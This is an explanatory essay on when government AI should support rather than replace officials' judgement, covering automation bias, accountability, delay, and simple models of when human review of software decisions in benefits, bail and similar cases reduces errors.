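# When government AI should support officials' judgement rather than make decisions

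## What it means for AI to support, and for a person to supervise

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions about particular people, or to help officials make them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) gives three examples. Judges consult computed risk assessments before deciding on bail or a sentence, child-protection workers use predictive models to choose which families to investigate, and welfare agencies use algorithms to determine who is eligible for benefits. The software's output may take effect by itself, or a person may watch it, have to approve it, or treat it as one piece of evidence among several. A government's choice among these arrangements should depend largely on what the person adds, and so on the kind of work officials do without software.

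### Officials and their discretion

The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the standard account of that work in *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969). He defined a street-level bureaucrat as a public employee who deals constantly with citizens, has a good deal of independence on the job, and can affect those citizens' lives extensively. He had police officers, teachers and lower-court judges in mind. A plainer name is front-line official, meaning a public employee who applies law or policy to particular people. Benefits caseworkers and soldiers at checkpoints both fit this description.

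These jobs are hard to automate because they involve discretion, an official's legal freedom to choose among outcomes based on the particular case. Police officers, for example, decide whom to arrest and whose behaviour to overlook. Some public work involves little discretion, such as traffic duty and handling gun-permit applications, which Lipsky (1980) mentions in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*. Lipsky gives three reasons why discretion tends to last where it exists. First, some situations, such as a police officer walking into a fight, are too complicated for instructions. Second, some situations call for a response to the person as well as to the category. People want consistent sentences, but they also want the judge to notice what is unusual about an offender. Third, discretion keeps up officials' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that officials can help them, though this has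 little to do with better decisions.

Adding rules does not remove officials' judgement. The welfare regulations Lipsky described were so long, and changed so often, that staff could not be expected to follow more than the basic ones. Officials also work around rules they dislike. When New York State introduced severe mandatory sentences for drug dealing, a district attorney began bringing lesser charges against methadone patients who had sold an occasional dose. When the Boston Housing Authority adopted a fixed rule for assigning homes, meant to integrate its projects racially, staff mislaid some applications, treated others as emergencies and went on favouring elderly white tenants. Anyone who wants to keep officials' judgement has to accept that it allows favouritism like the Boston staff's as well as leniency like the district attorney's.

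Officials working without AI don't read every file with care either. Lipsky's 1969 paper describes big-city lower courts where judges set bail and passed sentence without knowing the defendant's background, because tens of thousands of cases a year left no time to find out. Teachers and police officers, too, are trained to respond to individuals but then use shortcuts to deal with people in batches. In 1980, Lipsky still thought that society was not ready to leave decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats". Agencies have since handed many such decisions over to machines.

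### One claim, five arrangements

An invented case helps to show what officials can hand over to AI. A 54-year-old warehouse worker with a back injury claims a disability benefit. The law in this imaginary country grants it to anyone who cannot do sustained work for at least a year. Her file is eighty pages long. On page 12 a surgeon reports a good recovery, but on page 61 a physiotherapist, writing four months later, notes that she cannot sit for longer than twenty minutes.

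Without AI, a caseworker requests the records, reads as much of them as time allows, compares the surgeon's letter with the physiotherapist's note, decides, and orders payment or sends a refusal. The words "sustained work" leave room for judgement. The caseworker can also phone the claimant or order a new examination.

**AI gathers and summarises.** The software collects the records and writes a two-page summary. The caseworker still decides every legal question. But if the summary includes the surgeon's letter and omits the physiotherapist's note, the caseworker will probably refuse the claim and will have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

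**AI recommends.** The software also recommends refusing the claim and estimates a 31% chance that the claimant meets the legal test. The caseworker can follow the recommendation or decide against it, which is called an override. Both this arrangement and the summary are decision support, meaning that AI supplies information, a summary, a score or a recommendation to an official who decides.

**AI decides unless a person objects.** The software refuses a claim after ten days unless a caseworker steps in, so the refusal goes out even if the caseworker is ill or has four hundred claims to review.

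**AI decides alone.** This is an automated decision, which takes effect without any person judging the case. The claimant may have a right to appeal to a person, but only after the refusal. An essay on the constitutional-law site Verfassungsblog (2025) points out that online platforms often work this way. Software can make the first decision on a post, and European rules require qualified staff to be involved only afterwards.

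Engineers used to place such cases on a single ladder from all human to all machine. The best-known version, by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, had ten rungs. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the task itself into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For the disability claim the division of labour looks roughly like this:

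| Arrangement | Gathering | Analysing | Choosing | Acting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | Official | Official | Official | Official |
| AI gathers and summarises | AI | AI and official | Official | Official |
| AI recommends | AI | AI and official | Official, after seeing the AI's choice | Official |
| AI decides unless a person objects | AI | AI | AI, unless an official stops it | AI |
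| AI decides alone | AI | AI | AI | AI |

Most arguments about AI in government concern the "choosing" column. But as the missing physiotherapy note shows, software can settle a case two columns earlier without changing the official's legal powers. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A caseworker who used to read files now checks summaries, which takes a different skill and may well be duller work.

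Agencies can mix these arrangements. An agency might let software grant the simplest claims on its own and send the rest to caseworkers. This triage determines which cases get human attention, and how much. Whoever decides which claims count as simple therefore affects every claimant, even without judging individual cases.

### Being in the loop and judging better

"Human in the loop" is the usual phrase for this kind of safeguard. Strictly, it means that a person must act before an AI output takes effect, as when a caseworker has to accept or override a recommendation. A person is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself but the person watches and can stop it, as when a caseworker has ten days to stop a refusal. Many writers use "in the loop" more loosely. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) shows that the phrase covers trivial monitoring, a single action at the end of the process,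 and involved interaction, such as a caseworker questioning the software's reading of the file and sending it back for missing records.

So far this section has covered who must act and when. Whether the person judges any better with AI is a separate question. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines human augmentation as a person with AI doing better than the person alone, and synergy as the pair doing better than either the person or the AI alone. More loosely, augmentation means any use of AI to improve an official's own judgement. Suppose caseworkers alone get 70 of 100 test claims right and the software alone gets 80. If caseworkers using the software get 76, that is augmentation without synergy, while 85 would be both. A score of 66 would be neither, even if a caseworker signed every decision, so a human can be in the loop without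 any augmentation.

AI can also support officials without their supervising its decisions. For example, caseworkers might practise on closed files while an AI tutor comments on their reasoning. The tutor's output doesn't affect any claimant, so the caseworkers are not acting as a "human in the loop", but their later decisions may improve. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, published between 2020 and mid-2023, a human made the final decision in over 95% of the human-AI systems. On average, these systems performed better than humans alone, but not better than whichever of the human or the AI performed best alone.

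The right comparison depends on whether a government is free to automate the decision. If the law requires an official to decide, the software can't be used alone, so it is enough that the official does better with the software than without it (augmentation). Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a useful measure in such settings. If full automation is lawful and otherwise acceptable, involving an official who reduces the number of correct decisions from 80 to 76 needs a justification other than accuracy.

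*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) examines the many roles that a person supervising an AI system may play, of which catching errors is only one. A claimant may want somebody to answer for a refusal, or just to explain it. The article also warns of a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", in which policymakers see a fault in an algorithm and add a person to fix it without asking whether the combination works. Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* makes a similar assumption when it goes straight from defining the arrangement to claiming that it combines the strengths of humans and machines. It may do so, but that has to be measured and can't be established by definition.

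### How reviewers go wrong

Green uses "human oversight" to mean human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, not a public body's decision about whether to adopt the algorithm. The European Union's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), advises that how well such oversight works depends significantly on its design and on how an organisation carries it out. Research on automation, much of it older than modern AI, provides names for the ways oversight fails.

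Automation bias is relying on an automated output with less checking than the available evidence calls for. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the caseworker never learns of the physiotherapist's note. In a commission error, a person follows the machine despite contrary evidence, as when the caseworker reads the note but still refuses the claim because the system recommended it.

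In *Automation*, a 1990s report to NASA, Skitka measured both errors in 80 students doing a simulated flying task. Half had an aid that prompted them whenever a gauge or a position on the map needed a response. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges never were. The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events, and the aided students missed an average of 2.4 of those, compared with 0.2 for the students without an aid. It gave a wrong instruction on another six, and the students followed an average of 3.9 of those. The aided students guessed that the aid caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%, so blind faith does not seem to explain their errors. Over all 100 events, they still did better than the unaided group, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7.

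So a machine can improve people's average performance while making them worse at the cases it gets wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment, found something similar outside the cockpit. Correct computer advice cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%. Neither the cockpit aid nor the prescribing aid resembled today's AI, and the percentages surely do not carry over to a benefits office, but the pattern might.

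People can also under-rely on AI, rejecting advice that is better than their own judgement. A caseworker who has seen several false alarms might dismiss a correct warning that the earnings record in the file belongs to a different person of the same name. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance misuse and under-reliance disuse. An override can therefore correct an error or introduce one, so a count of overrides means little until somebody finds out which decisions were right.

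Selective adherence means following AI advice more readily when it fits what one already believes. A caseworker who thinks that people with back pain exaggerate may accept every recommendation to refuse their claims but reopen the file whenever the software recommends payment. *Michael is better than Mehmet* examines this habit in hiring. It is harder to spot than plain over-reliance because the official sometimes overrides the software and can point to those cases as proof of independence.

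Rubber-stamping means approving AI outputs without examining the cases, as when an official signs two hundred refusals in an afternoon without opening a file. Officials may do this because they lack time, even if they do not trust the software. Lipsky's judges also hurried through their lists, and they had no computers. Wagner et al. (2025) ask what decision options reviewers have, what data they see and whether they have enough time to decide. It is sensible to ask these questions before blaming reviewers' psychology.

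### What there is to check

A reviewer's job also depends on the kind of software. A risk score estimates, from recorded data, how likely a person is to do or suffer something. A judge cannot show that a 30% risk of missing trial is wrong for one defendant, because the estimate is consistent with the defendant either appearing or not. But the judge can add a fact that is missing from the data, for example that the defendant missed an earlier hearing because they were in hospital.

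Matching systems compare one record with many others. Face recognition, the most familiar kind, takes a picture of an unknown person and returns the stored faces that most resemble it. A candidate either is or is not the person in the picture, but comparing the two faces closely is a weak check because the software chose the candidate for resemblance. An officer needs a different kind of evidence, such as where the candidate was that day.

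Language models produce text by predicting likely words, and an agency can use them at any of the four stages, from summarising a file to drafting the refusal letter. Their typical error is a fluent but unfounded statement. *Black Box Warning*, written in 2023 about medical advice from the models of that time, argued that readers easily overlook such errors because people tend to defer to automated aids. Models have improved greatly since then, so the errors are rarer, though not necessarily easier to notice. A caseworker can check the statements in a summary within minutes if each one has a page number. Page numbers don't help with what the summary leaves out, such as the note on page 61, so the caseworker has to go back to the file to find it.

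## Arguments for and against leaving the judgement to officials

Sending the caseworker back to the file takes time, and other claimants are waiting. It is worth doing only if the caseworker can make something of the physiotherapist's note that the software could not. People who believe this usually conclude that AI should advise officials and leave the decision to them. Their argument has three premises:

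1. Many public decisions turn on facts or values that are not in the record.
2. An official with authority over the case can weigh those facts and values, and can answer for the reasons.
3. Advice from AI leaves that ability intact.

Even if all three are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Suppose that in a hundred claims a caseworker notices five where unusual facts change the right answer, but misjudges ten ordinary claims that software would have got right. If every error counts the same, keeping the caseworker makes the decisions worse overall. So the argument also needs a comparison between what officials add and the errors and delay they cause.

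### Facts and values missing from the record

The first premise draws on individual justice, the idea that the state should judge each person on the facts of that person's case. The computing researcher Reuben Binns argues, in Green's summary, that it requires human judgement in decisions that involve ethical and contextual analysis. Suppose that 19 out of 20 past claimants with a surgeon's letter like the one on page 12 went back to work. That is good evidence for a prediction, but it can't show whether this claimant will be an exception. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, sees a conflict between the authority of predictive algorithms, which comes from patterns across a population, and that of the law, which has traditionally relied on a careful look at the individual.

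An algorithm can miss an ordinary fact that an official would notice. In 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled residents needed, and used an algorithm instead. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, report that the new system cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". A nurse in the room would be very unlikely to have made that mistake. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that relying too heavily on what can be counted changes the nature of the decision. In Arkansas, the decision came to depend on which items on a list applied to the man rather than on what help he needed.

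Many public decisions, however, don't require attention to each person's circumstances. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Aziz Huq (2020) compares a speed limit of 50 miles per hour with an instruction to "drive reasonably". A driver can offer many relevant facts under the instruction, but almost none under the speed limit. When the law fixes in advance which facts count, Huq points out, other facts about a person don't affect the result. Even an open-ended standard may develop into fairly predictable sub-rules after officials have applied it thousands of times.

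But a rule still has to be applied to true facts. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom an automated background check wrongly flagged when she sought federal housing assistance. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq argues that if a database contains errors or a model ignores a relevant kind of fact, the agency should repair the system by correcting the data or adding the fact, which helps everyone in the same position. This seems right for errors that recur, but it does little for a circumstance that comes up only once, because the system will have no field for it. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022), which deals with such cases, proposes judging a rule by three factors: how individualised it is, how uncertain it is, and how much harm it may do.

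Huq also accepts that machines should not make morally charged judgements, and should not be used where there is nothing suitable to predict. This brings his position closer to Binns's than his article's title suggests. The dispute is over decisions such as bail and welfare, which Huq treats largely as predictions but others think involve moral judgement throughout.

### Officials who can weigh the case and explain it

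The second premise is partly about who gives the reasons. Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, argues that due process depends on a responsible person putting reasons into language that another person can understand. He wants automation to complement professionals and opposes most attempts to substitute for them. One of his examples is a red-light camera system that takes fines straight from drivers' bank accounts, with no appeal. No police officer's prejudice affects the fine, but the people who wrote the code still exercised judgement, and the driver can't ask them to explain it. Pasquale writes mainly about lawyers in civil practice and accepts that a chatbot can issue a fishing licence, but he also says that bureaucrats should not be allowed to hide behind algorithms.

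A democratic version of this argument appears in Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's work on "role-reversible" judgement, which is reviewed on the legal-scholarship site Jotwell. The principle is that anyone who dispenses justice should also be subject to the laws they apply. A judge who sends people to prison could be imprisoned too, but software could not.

Calo and Citron argue that automation can undermine the case for giving agencies power at all. On the usual account, American legislatures delegate power to agencies because agencies have expertise and can respond flexibly to a complicated world. But in the Arkansas litigation, officials admitted that they did not know how their own system worked. Calo and Citron ask why an agency that gives up both its expertise and its discretion should keep its power, when Congress could hire the software company itself. They concede that their examples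 come from lawsuits, which may have exposed only the worst systems, or only a few of many bad ones. Two decades of evidence make them sceptical that officials will become experts in the software and keep some discretion over its use, but they allow that this is possible. Their argument therefore leaves room for automation by agencies that understand their tools.

Leaving the judgement to officials gives little protection to a claimant whose caseworker is careless or prejudiced. Two caseworkers may well disagree about the same file, so a claimant's income can depend on which of them handles it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such unwanted variation noise, as distinct from bias, which pushes decisions in one direction. A fixed scoring formula removes this noise because the same inputs always produce the same score. A language model, however, may give a different answer when run again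 on the same inputs. Huq cites American sentencing as a warning. After the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges grew, and in some jurisdictions they almost doubled. *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022) treats human decision-making as an algorithm too, arguably one that is more complex and easier to abuse than digital ones.

In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, the law professor Cary Coglianese (2021) expects algorithms to make more accurate decisions than officials do, and thinks they may carry out the wishes of democratic institutions more faithfully. That could matter in cases like Boston's, where housing staff mislaid applications to get around an integration rule. Coglianese worries most that an automated state would lack empathy, but warns against overstating how much of it today's bureaucracies have. Huq doubts that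 human contact is always kinder. A benefit claimant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger hurry through their failings, and may prefer a machine.

Huq would instead give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. The system would have to avoid flawed training data, meet the industry's usual performance standards, and respect due process, privacy and equality. A person in Taylor's position could complain that the system was faulty, but would have no general right to a fresh decision by an official. Huq opposes that right because reviewers introduce new errors as well as correcting old ones, and because people with money or education are more likely to appeal, whether or not they deserve to win.

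The best reply is that a machine's errors can affect far more people. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, distinguish the "retail bias" of individual officials from the "wholesale bias" of a system that applies the same fault to everyone. A biased formula consistently harms people across the country, rather than only those on one prejudiced official's caseload. But one correction to the formula can help all of them, whereas retraining ten thousand caseworkers is slow. Whether wholesale bias is worse therefore depends largely on how soon somebody finds the fault and whether the agency will fix it. Some variation between officials may also be a response to facts missing from the researcher's data, rather than noise, although Huq doubts that this explains much of the variation in sentencing.

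Legal argument shows that the second premise is about what officials can do, and that an official with four minutes per case may not be able to do it. It can't settle which side makes fewer errors.

### Advice that leaves judgement intact

Defenders of decision support often skip the third premise, perhaps because it seems true by definition that an official who makes the decision has kept their judgement intact. The US Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT, gives good reason to doubt this. According to *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert 2026), examiners must use eCAT when they first decide a disability claim. The regulations set out a five-step test, and eCAT takes the examiner through it in a series of screens with required fields. It determines the order in which the examiner considers evidence, the options available at each stage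 and how the examiner explains the result. It then produces a standard document that serves as the agency's official explanation.

The examiner still decides every claim under the same regulations. But if eCAT's screens don't allow for a lawful line of reasoning, the examiner might not follow it, and the official explanation won't mention it. A court that later reads the explanation can't tell whether the examiner rejected that reasoning or never had the chance to use it. In version 9.0, for example, the agency changed the software's settings so that examiners could no longer use medical-vocational rule 204.00 to direct a determination, but it did not amend the regulation.

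That change may have been good, since it was meant to stop examiners using the rule inadvertently. Talbert, a data scientist writing an opinion piece, doesn't identify a claimant who lost because of eCAT's design. He has stronger evidence from Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which removed "release" from the recommendations its risk-assessment tool could make. One study estimated that this halved releases.

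Neither example depends on a sophisticated prediction. A language model could influence an examiner even more, for instance by writing the explanation before the examiner has read the evidence. To disagree, the examiner would then have to delete a plausible paragraph, which takes more effort and confidence than writing on a blank page.

Paper forms also steer people, and a required field can make an examiner look at evidence they would otherwise have skipped. So the third premise can be true, but only if the agency designs the system to make it true. Talbert wants agencies to disclose how such systems order and restrict reasoning, and to consider public consultation before changes that substantially alter the available reasoning or the results. He would apply this only to mandatory systems that both restrict lawful reasoning and shape the record that courts review. An agency could also include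 an option for reasons not on the list and check how often examiners use it, though if they never do, either the list is complete or the option is too much trouble to use.

### Who takes the blame

Defenders of human decisions argue that a person can be held responsible, but that person may have had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the human operator in such cases to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame when something goes wrong, which protects the technological system.

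One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident worse. But managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began, and had kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the meltdown, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error.

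Staff in a benefits office can find themselves in a similar position to those in a nuclear plant. Adensamer and colleagues note that employees usually have no say in whether their organisation adopts decision-support software, yet they remain responsible for the decisions and their managers expect them to work faster. If the summary omits the physiotherapist's note, the caseworker is still responsible for the refusal. Green similarly argues that rules on human oversight let agencies and vendors shift accountability onto front-line staff.

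This adds a condition to the argument from responsibility but doesn't refute it. Adensamer and colleagues hold that people can be responsible for decisions made with such a system only if they have the skills and knowledge to understand and question it. They would also need time to do so and the authority to disagree. When they lack these, it would be more honest for the agency to say that the software decides and to name the manager who chose it, so that claimants at least know whom to complain about.

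### The cost of waiting

A claimant may wait months for a decision, a delay the argument so far has left out by comparing only good decisions with bad ones. Huq cites the American judge Henry Friendly, who observed that every safeguard uses limited resources, so beyond some point the benefit of adding another does not justify using more of them.

Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims a month and its caseworkers can decide only 800 properly. After a year, 2,400 people are waiting, and a new claimant is three months from a decision. If software could grant the 300 clearest claims each month, caseworkers would have only 700 left to decide, and the queue would shrink by 100 a month. Some of the automatic grants would be mistakes, and Huq rightly points out that money paid to the wrong person could have gone to somebody in need. But the people in the queue are going without money too, including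 those with complicated claims who most need a caseworker's attention.

The office could hire more caseworkers instead. Calo and Citron think deliberate underfunding is the most plausible reason agencies turned to automation. They quote the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who observed that people blame the motor-vehicle office for its long queues and not the legislature that refuses to pay for more staff. The legislature may well be to blame, but whoever runs the office this year has to work within the existing budget. Delay is therefore a strong reason to use software where it can safely grant claims or speed up the paperwork. It is a much weaker reason to let software refuse claims, since a quick wrongful refusal may leave the claimant no better off than a long wait.

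### Five decisions put to the test

**Bail.** Whether a defendant is likely to miss trial is partly a statistical question, and Huq includes bail among the decisions where machines can make useful predictions. How much risk justifies jailing someone who has not been convicted is a question of value, which records cannot settle. The first premise therefore holds for the decision as a whole, even if a score helps with part of it. The second holds only if the judge has time to learn about the defendant, and Lipsky's big-city judges did not. The Center for Justice Innovation's *A Line in the Sand* (2025) proposes a moratorium on AI in decisions between detention and release, but would allow AI to summarise case notes and suggest services for clients. This division is sensible so long as only case managers see the summaries. If judges see them too, a summary that omits a defendant's steady job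 could do as much damage as a bad score, and the third premise would again be in doubt.

**Benefit eligibility.** The answer varies across the form. A test of age or income leaves little to weigh, so the first premise mostly fails, and an official is useful mainly for finding errors in the data. The "sustained work" test does call for judgement, and a caseworker with time to investigate satisfies the second premise, but eCAT shows how the third can fail. Delay also matters more here than in most other cases, because claimants may have nothing else to live on. It seems best to grant clear claims automatically and have officials decide the doubtful ones and all refusals.

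A neighbour phones a child-protection hotline to report screaming next door. The most important evidence may be what the caller says, which is not yet in any database. The call-taker can ask whether the screaming has happened before and who else lives in the house, so the first two premises are strongest here. Still, there is good reason to have software search old records, which may show something neither person on the line knows, such as three earlier reports from a different address. Whether the software should also give the call-taker a score is less clear, because a low score might lead the call-taker to stop asking questions too soon. A mistake could put a family through a needless investigation or leave a child in danger.

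**Exam grades.** When an exam goes ahead, a machine can mark multiple-choice answers, and an official can add little. If the exam is cancelled and somebody has to estimate the grades, the first premise becomes very strong. A model based on a school's past results has almost no information about a pupil who has improved a lot this year. Her teacher knows about the improvement, but teachers differ in generosity and want their own pupils to do well, so the second premise is weak. Individual appeals may not solve the problem. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* argues that they would tend to make the results more regressive than the machine's grades alone, even if the machine makes mistakes. That is a reason not to rely on appeals, but it hardly shows that the model's grades were fair. Setting another exam would be better than either.

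**The use of force.** A soldier at a checkpoint has to decide whether the driver of an approaching car is attacking or has failed to see the sign. The relevant facts are in front of the soldier and may change within a second, and the decision to kill somebody is as morally charged as any that a state makes. Huq's own limits on machine decisions would rule out leaving this one to a machine. He also suggests that keeping a person involved may restrain the use of lethal drones, because fully automated force would be cheaper to use. The third premise is the weakest here. If a system marks the car as hostile and the soldier has two seconds to respond, the soldier can't do much independent judging but will probably take the blame for a mistake. A barrier further up the road might help by giving the soldier more time. With an incoming missile, there may be no time for a person to act, but there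 is also much less to weigh, provided that the system has identified the missile correctly.

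## Models of when human review improves decisions

Whether officials correct more errors than they introduce depends on what they know, how often the software is wrong and how long they have for each case. A few simple models show how these factors combine.

### What the official knows and the software doesn't

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) offers a framework for comparing judges with risk scores. Risk-score software predicts an outcome, such as whether a defendant will miss trial, from recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history, which the paper calls X. A judge can use X too, but may also notice unrecorded things, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, which the paper calls U, for "unobservables". The judge's prediction also picks up noise, meaning influences that reveal little or nothing about the outcome, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's tiredness.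 In the disability claim, the surgeon's letter belongs to X, the claimant's struggle to get out of a chair at her interview belongs to U, and the caseworker's bad night's sleep is noise.

Human review improves decisions when the gain from unrecorded information (U) exceeds the loss from noise. People also weigh recorded facts inconsistently, which adds to the loss. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss a 2018 study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in which judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. A model trained to imitate the judges did better at reducing crime than the judges did. The model had no access to U, but it also avoided the judges' inconsistency from day to day, which seems to have mattered more in this case.

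A 2025 study by Victoria Angelova and colleagues suggests that this varies from judge to judge, though it covered only 62 judges. Some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, and these judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict misbehaviour. Both groups were using extra information, and presumably both thought it was relevant. An official who is confident of having spotted something therefore gives us poor evidence that it belongs to U.

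### The break-even rule

Suppose that the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong outputs and spoils a share *w* of the right ones. After review, the errors that remain are the wrong outputs the reviewer missed plus the right ones the reviewer spoiled, or *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*. This is lower than the original error rate *e* only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

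The left side is the share of all cases in which the reviewer corrects a wrong output, and the right side is the share in which the reviewer changes a right output to a wrong one. If the software errs in 10% of cases, there are nine right outputs for every wrong one, so the reviewer must be more than 9 times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one. If it errs in 2% of cases, the reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely. A reviewer who corrects half of all wrong outputs therefore reduces total errors only by spoiling fewer than about 5.6% of the right ones in the first case, or about 1% in the second.

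People can miss this target by a wide margin. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants judged whether statements were lies with help from a model that was right 90% of the time, but they were right only 76% of the time. They must therefore have misjudged at least 14 of every 90 statements the model got right, or about 16%. At that rate, correcting all the model's errors would not have made up for the damage. People are bad at detecting lies, so these participants probably had a lot of noise and very little U, whereas a caseworker who can phone a doctor has more U.

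The rule covers only accuracy and treats all errors as equally bad. Applying it also requires finding out which outputs were right. A benefits agency can do this by having senior staff thoroughly investigate a random sample of claims. This is harder with bail. If a judge jails a defendant whom the software rated as low-risk, nobody learns whether that person would have turned up for trial, so some of the judge's mistaken overrides are never discovered.

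### What happens as the software improves

As software improves, reviewers must perform better to improve its decisions, but they may instead perform worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so *c* may fall along with *e*. It also warns that the number of errors can increase even when the error rate falls. If AI helps people submit three times as many applications to an agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, the number of harmful approvals rises by half.

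Reviewers also have less reason to check carefully as the software improves. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model a reviewer who earns a bonus for each correct output. A reviewer who accepts everything still earns the bonus whenever the software is right, so careful checking can earn more only when the software errs. If the error rate drops from 10% to 2%, the bonus must be five times as large to motivate the same effort. Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme based only on observed accuracy, the pay needed to keep reviewers checking grows without limit as the software's error rate approaches zero.

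Officials are usually paid a salary, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But a manager who judges caseworkers by their error rates has much the same difficulty. If the software is right 98% of the time, a caseworker who accepts all its answers without opening a file will also be right 98% of the time, and the most diligent colleague can do only two percentage points better.

Yin and colleagues' remedy is to plant some outputs the agency knows are wrong and reward reviewers for catching them. The reward for effort then depends on how many errors the agency plants, however good the software is. In a benefits office, the planted errors would have to look like the software's real ones, and the agency would have to make sure none reached a claimant.

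Reviewers' effort also depends on how capable they think the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers who misjudge this, which affects their effort and so whether a better AI improves the joint result.

Officials can still improve decisions when software is accurate on average, because its remaining errors may be concentrated in a recognisable group of cases, perhaps those in which U matters most. If software errs on 2% of claims overall but on a third of those involving several medical conditions, a reviewer of that group needs to be only about twice as likely to change a wrong output as a right one to reduce errors. It therefore makes sense to ask which cases people should review.

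### Dividing the cases

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, treat this as a problem of spending a limited budget of human effort. A planner divides the cases into a set S, which the software decides alone, and a set T, which goes to people. For each case *x*, the software's expected error is *g*(*x*), and people's expected error after *k* units of effort is *f*(*x*, *k*). The planner chooses the two sets, and the effort for each case in T, so as to minimise

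(sum of *g*(*x*) over S) + (sum of *f*(*x*, *k*) over T)

without spending more effort than the budget allows. Automating everything and automating nothing are the two extremes, and the best solution usually lies somewhere between them.

Raghu and colleagues tested the idea on photographs of the retina, which doctors use to diagnose an eye disease caused by diabetes. Doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm about 4%. When the algorithm handled some of the photographs and doctors spent the time this saved on the rest, the error rate fell to about 3.5%. It fell because the doctors and the algorithm struggled with different images, and because several doctors looked at the hard ones. The gain didn't depend on U, since the doctors saw the same photographs as the algorithm.

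Sorting the images well was crucial. Ranking them by the algorithm's uncertainty helped, and training separate models to predict the doctors' errors and the algorithm's errors helped more. With the second method, the algorithm made no errors on the 44% of images ranked most suitable for it. Even someone who considers an algorithm's error ten times as bad as a doctor's could let the algorithm handle those images.

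*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) concludes that an organisation that can review only a fixed number of cases, and wants to get as many decisions right as possible, should send people the cases whose predicted probability is closest to 50%.

Sorting cases by uncertainty works only if the software gives high uncertainty ratings to the cases it is likely to get wrong. When the decisive fact is missing from the record, the software may give a wrong answer with a high confidence rating, as with the Arkansas amputee. An agency that sorts cases this way should therefore also send officials a random sample of the cases that look easy.

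### A worked example

In this example with invented figures, a benefits office has 1,000 claims to decide and 100 hours of staff time. Its software errs on 4% of the 800 routine claims and 34% of the 200 complex ones, which makes 32 + 68 = 100 errors.

If staff decide all 1,000 claims themselves, they have six minutes for each and get 12% wrong, or 120 claims. If they use that time to review the software's output instead, they correct 30% of its 100 errors but change 5% of its 900 right answers to wrong ones, which leaves 115 errors. If the software decides the 800 routine claims alone, staff have half an hour for each of the 200 complex ones and get 10% of them wrong, or 20 claims. The software's 32 errors on routine claims bring the total to 52.

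| Arrangement | Staff time | Errors in 1,000 claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software decides everything | None | 100 |
| Staff decide everything | 6 minutes per claim | 120 |
| Staff review every output | 6 minutes per claim | 115 |
| Software decides routine claims, staff decide complex ones | 30 minutes per complex claim | 52 |

Reviewing every output leads to more errors than using the software alone, even though reviewers are six times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. Because the software errs on 10% of claims overall, they would need to be more than nine times as likely for review to reduce errors. Reviewers correct about 20 errors and introduce about 7 on complex claims, but correct about 10 and introduce 38 on routine claims. If they reviewed only the complex claims, still at six minutes each, there would be about 86 errors in total and the office would have 80 hours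 left over.

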